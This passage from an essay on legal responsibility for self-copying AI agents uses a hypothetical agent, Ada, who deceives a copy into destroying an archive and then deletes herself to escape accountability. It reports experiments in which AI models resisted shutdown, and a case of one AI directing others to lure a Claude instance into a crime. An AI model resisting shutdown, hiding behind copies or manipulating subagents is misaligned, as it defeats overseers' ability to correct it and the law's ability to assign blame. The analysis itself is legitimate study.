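Rubel and colleagues distinguish agency laundering from a responsibility gap, because someone who launders their agency is responsible and hides it. Ada can do this whether or not she designs the split. If she wrote the clean-up rules carelessly and never meant to harm the archive, she might still tell her rival that the process is automatic and refer him to the fourth copy, which refers him to the third. Ada isn't guilty of destroying the archive, because carelessness isn't enough for that crime. But she still owes her rival an explanation, and she is using the copies to avoid giving one.

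### Responsible but gone

In version 5, Ada is responsible for destroying the archive but can't be held to account for it. The same is true of a poisoner who dies before the trial. Few humans would choose death to avoid prison, but deletion may be a much smaller loss to a mind that expects a copy to carry on.

Some weak evidence suggests that AI systems might see it that way. Arbel and colleagues describe experiments by Palisade Research in which AI models could interfere with being shut down. Models that already resisted did so more often after reading that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again. Arbel and colleagues think that at least some models may therefore care about their copies as they care about themselves. The models might also have reacted to the dramatic wording. But if Ada cares about her copies this way, threatening to punish only the original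 won't deter her much.

Whether a court could fairly punish a survivor instead depends on what was in its past when it separated from Ada.

| What survives | Is it responsible for the loss of the archive? |
|---|---|
| A copy that Ada deceived after the split | No |
| A copy that knew everything and erased the archive | Yes, because of its own choice |
| A backup saved before Ada thought of the plan | No |
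| A backup saved after she had deceived the copy | Yes, as a continuer of the Ada who did it |
| A successor made after the archive was gone | Yes, for the same reason |

Restoring an old backup creates a loophole. Suppose Ada's computer saves a backup of her every Monday. On Tuesday she thinks of the plan, deceives the copy and deletes herself, knowing that a technician will restore Monday's backup on Wednesday. The restored Ada is innocent because she never had the plan. Yet on Wednesday she could be identical in every detail to an Ada who had stayed in existence and erased her memory of Tuesday. That Ada would still be guilty, since forgetting a crime doesn't cancel responsibility for it.

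So Tuesday's Ada can escape punishment by giving up one day's memories, if she is content to carry on as the person she was on Monday. Punishing the restored Ada would close this loophole, but she would be punished despite having done nothing. A court could still take away any profit from the crime, since even an innocent person has no right to keep stolen money. The loophole also disappears if Ada made Monday's backup as part of the plan, because the restored Ada would then have already planned the crime.

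### One sentence, fifty copies

If Ada divides after committing the crime, every resulting copy has the crime in its past. In *Re: Uploading*, a message to an internet mailing list, Sandberg (1997) recalled a comic story about an amoeba-like alien convicted of selling pornography. Biologists on Earth had used the pictures to illustrate cell division in their textbooks. The alien divided, and both new individuals claimed innocence and pointed out that they were under age.

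Sandberg proposed that all copies should be equally responsible for what they did in their shared past, and that all should be punished. On this view, making more copies doesn't reduce each one's guilt. He would also divide their property fairly between them and have them renegotiate contracts such as marriage.

The table compares three rules for a ten-year sentence when the offender has become fifty copies.

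| Rule | What each copy faces | Total time in prison |
|---|---|---|
| Every copy serves the full sentence | 10 years | 500 years |
| The copies divide the sentence | about 73 days | 10 years |
| A court picks one copy at random | a 2% chance of 10 years | 10 years |

Dividing the sentence rewards anyone who can make copies quickly. Walker's objection to letting people escape guilt by forking applies to this rule too, since serving 73 days for a serious crime is nearly an escape. A lottery has a similar fault, because each copy has a 98% chance of going free. Under the full-sentence rule, copying brings no advantage, and an offender who cares about her copies has a strong reason not to make any.

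That rule is the best of the three, but it is severe. One crime leads to five hundred years of imprisonment, and a stranger who copied a prisoner without her consent would double the total. A court could find every copy fully guilty and still give shorter sentences when the copying had nothing to do with avoiding punishment. The rival, however, lost one archive and should be compensated for it once, out of whatever property the copies have divided.

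### Finding the right copy

These rules are useful only if investigators can tell which copy did what. *Rules*, a chapter of Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em*, is fairly optimistic about this. It describes a hypothetical society of "ems", human minds that run as software and can be copied. Investigators there could use an archived copy of a mind, saved just before an important event, to work out what that mind knew and intended. If someone had erased an em, investigators could ask a close copy about the erased em's wishes.

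In version 5, an Ada archived an hour before her deletion would be an excellent witness. But if she was saved after deceiving the copy, she might also be a defendant, since she would be answering questions about her own crime. A copy that separated from Ada long before then would be safer to question but less useful, because it could describe her character but not her recent decisions.

Hanson also describes a legitimate use for deletion. A short-lived copy of a police officer could search someone's private data, report only that it had found nothing illegal, and then be deleted. In a society that used such copies, a mind's deletion after a task wouldn't necessarily mean it had something to hide.

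Arbel and colleagues are more worried, because an AI can hide its identity by creating more instances, which is far easier than stealing a human identity or setting up a false company. They use an example of identical twins, Anna and Betty, to explain what identification has to achieve. Whenever either twin does wrong, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, the law can deter Betty only by punishing Betty. But if each twin is satisfied as long as one of them gets what she wants, Anna will confess to Betty's crimes and give her own property to Betty before a court can seize it. To deter these twins, the law has to punish both, whichever of them acted.

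This makes sense if both twins took part, for example because Anna's confessions were part of the scheme. If Anna only shared Betty's aims, punishing her would be as unfair as punishing the early copy of Ada. The authors mention a Brazilian court that ordered two identical twins to pay child support because a DNA test couldn't show which was the father and neither would admit it. One of them was paying for a child who wasn't his, but that is a smaller injustice than being imprisoned for a crime someone else committed.

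Their algorithmic corporation would help in both of Ada's cases, because investigators could trace an action to the corporation and its owner even if the AI that acted no longer existed. In version 4, the four steps would lead back to one defendant, which couldn't plead that a subagent had exceeded its authority because the law wouldn't recognise the subagent as a separate actor. In version 5, the defendant and its money would survive Ada's deletion.

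A criminal court would still have to ask what the corporation knew and intended. If each of its AI agents had only a harmless piece of the plan, the court would face the same problem as in the Bank of New England case.

The corporation can also disappear. Under Arbel and colleagues' proposal, its human owner would normally lose no more than their stake in it, although courts could take the owner's other property if the corporation had too little money or served as cover for fraud. They expect the cost of registering and funding each corporation to stop AI agents from creating huge numbers of them. But an agent planning one very profitable crime might pay that cost, move the money and abandon the corporation, as Ada abandons herself in version 5. Arbel and colleagues also recognise the objection that losing money afterwards won't deter an AI that needs to succeed only once to cause a catastrophe.

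They don't expect enough people to adopt the scheme voluntarily, partly because someone hit by an AI-driven car had no chance to check who was behind the AI. They would eventually require AI agents that deal with the public to register, and businesses to check the agents' credentials.

### What Ada does to the copy

When Ada lies to a copy, she harms the copy as well as her rival. The copy has destroyed something valuable that it might have wanted to protect, and it may feel terrible when it finds out. It is also the obvious suspect, because the logs show that it erased the archive and Ada's grudge gives it a motive. Arbel and colleagues describe a similar trap, in which a user gets one AI to direct others that lure an innocent instance of Claude into helping with a crime.

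In version 5 the copy is even worse off. Its defence is that Ada told it the archive was obsolete, and the only person who could confirm this no longer exists. If Ada also destroyed the message and her archived states, she removed the evidence that would have cleared the copy. A court might convict it by mistake.

Ada could reply that she has wronged only herself. That depends on the copy being the same person as she is, and even then the part of her life that suffers is not the part that made the decision. She could also say that the copy would have agreed if she had asked. If she believed that, she had little reason to lie, except perhaps to keep the copy innocent. That might be kind, but it would still deny the copy the choice of whether to take part in a crime and risk the blame.

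A copy trimmed after Ada made her plan is in a weaker position to complain. If she accepted the risk on its behalf before the split, that acceptance is part of the copy's own past. People sometimes agree to be deceived, as in a medical trial where some patients receive a placebo, but those patients know they are in a trial and can leave. The trimmed copy doesn't know it agreed to anything, so it can't change its mind.

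An orchestrator can wrong a subagent in this way only if the subagent has interests of its own, and nobody has established whether it does. Even if it has none, the orchestrator may still wrong the person whose account the subagent was using, because investigators who trace the deletion to the subagent's credentials may suspect that person.
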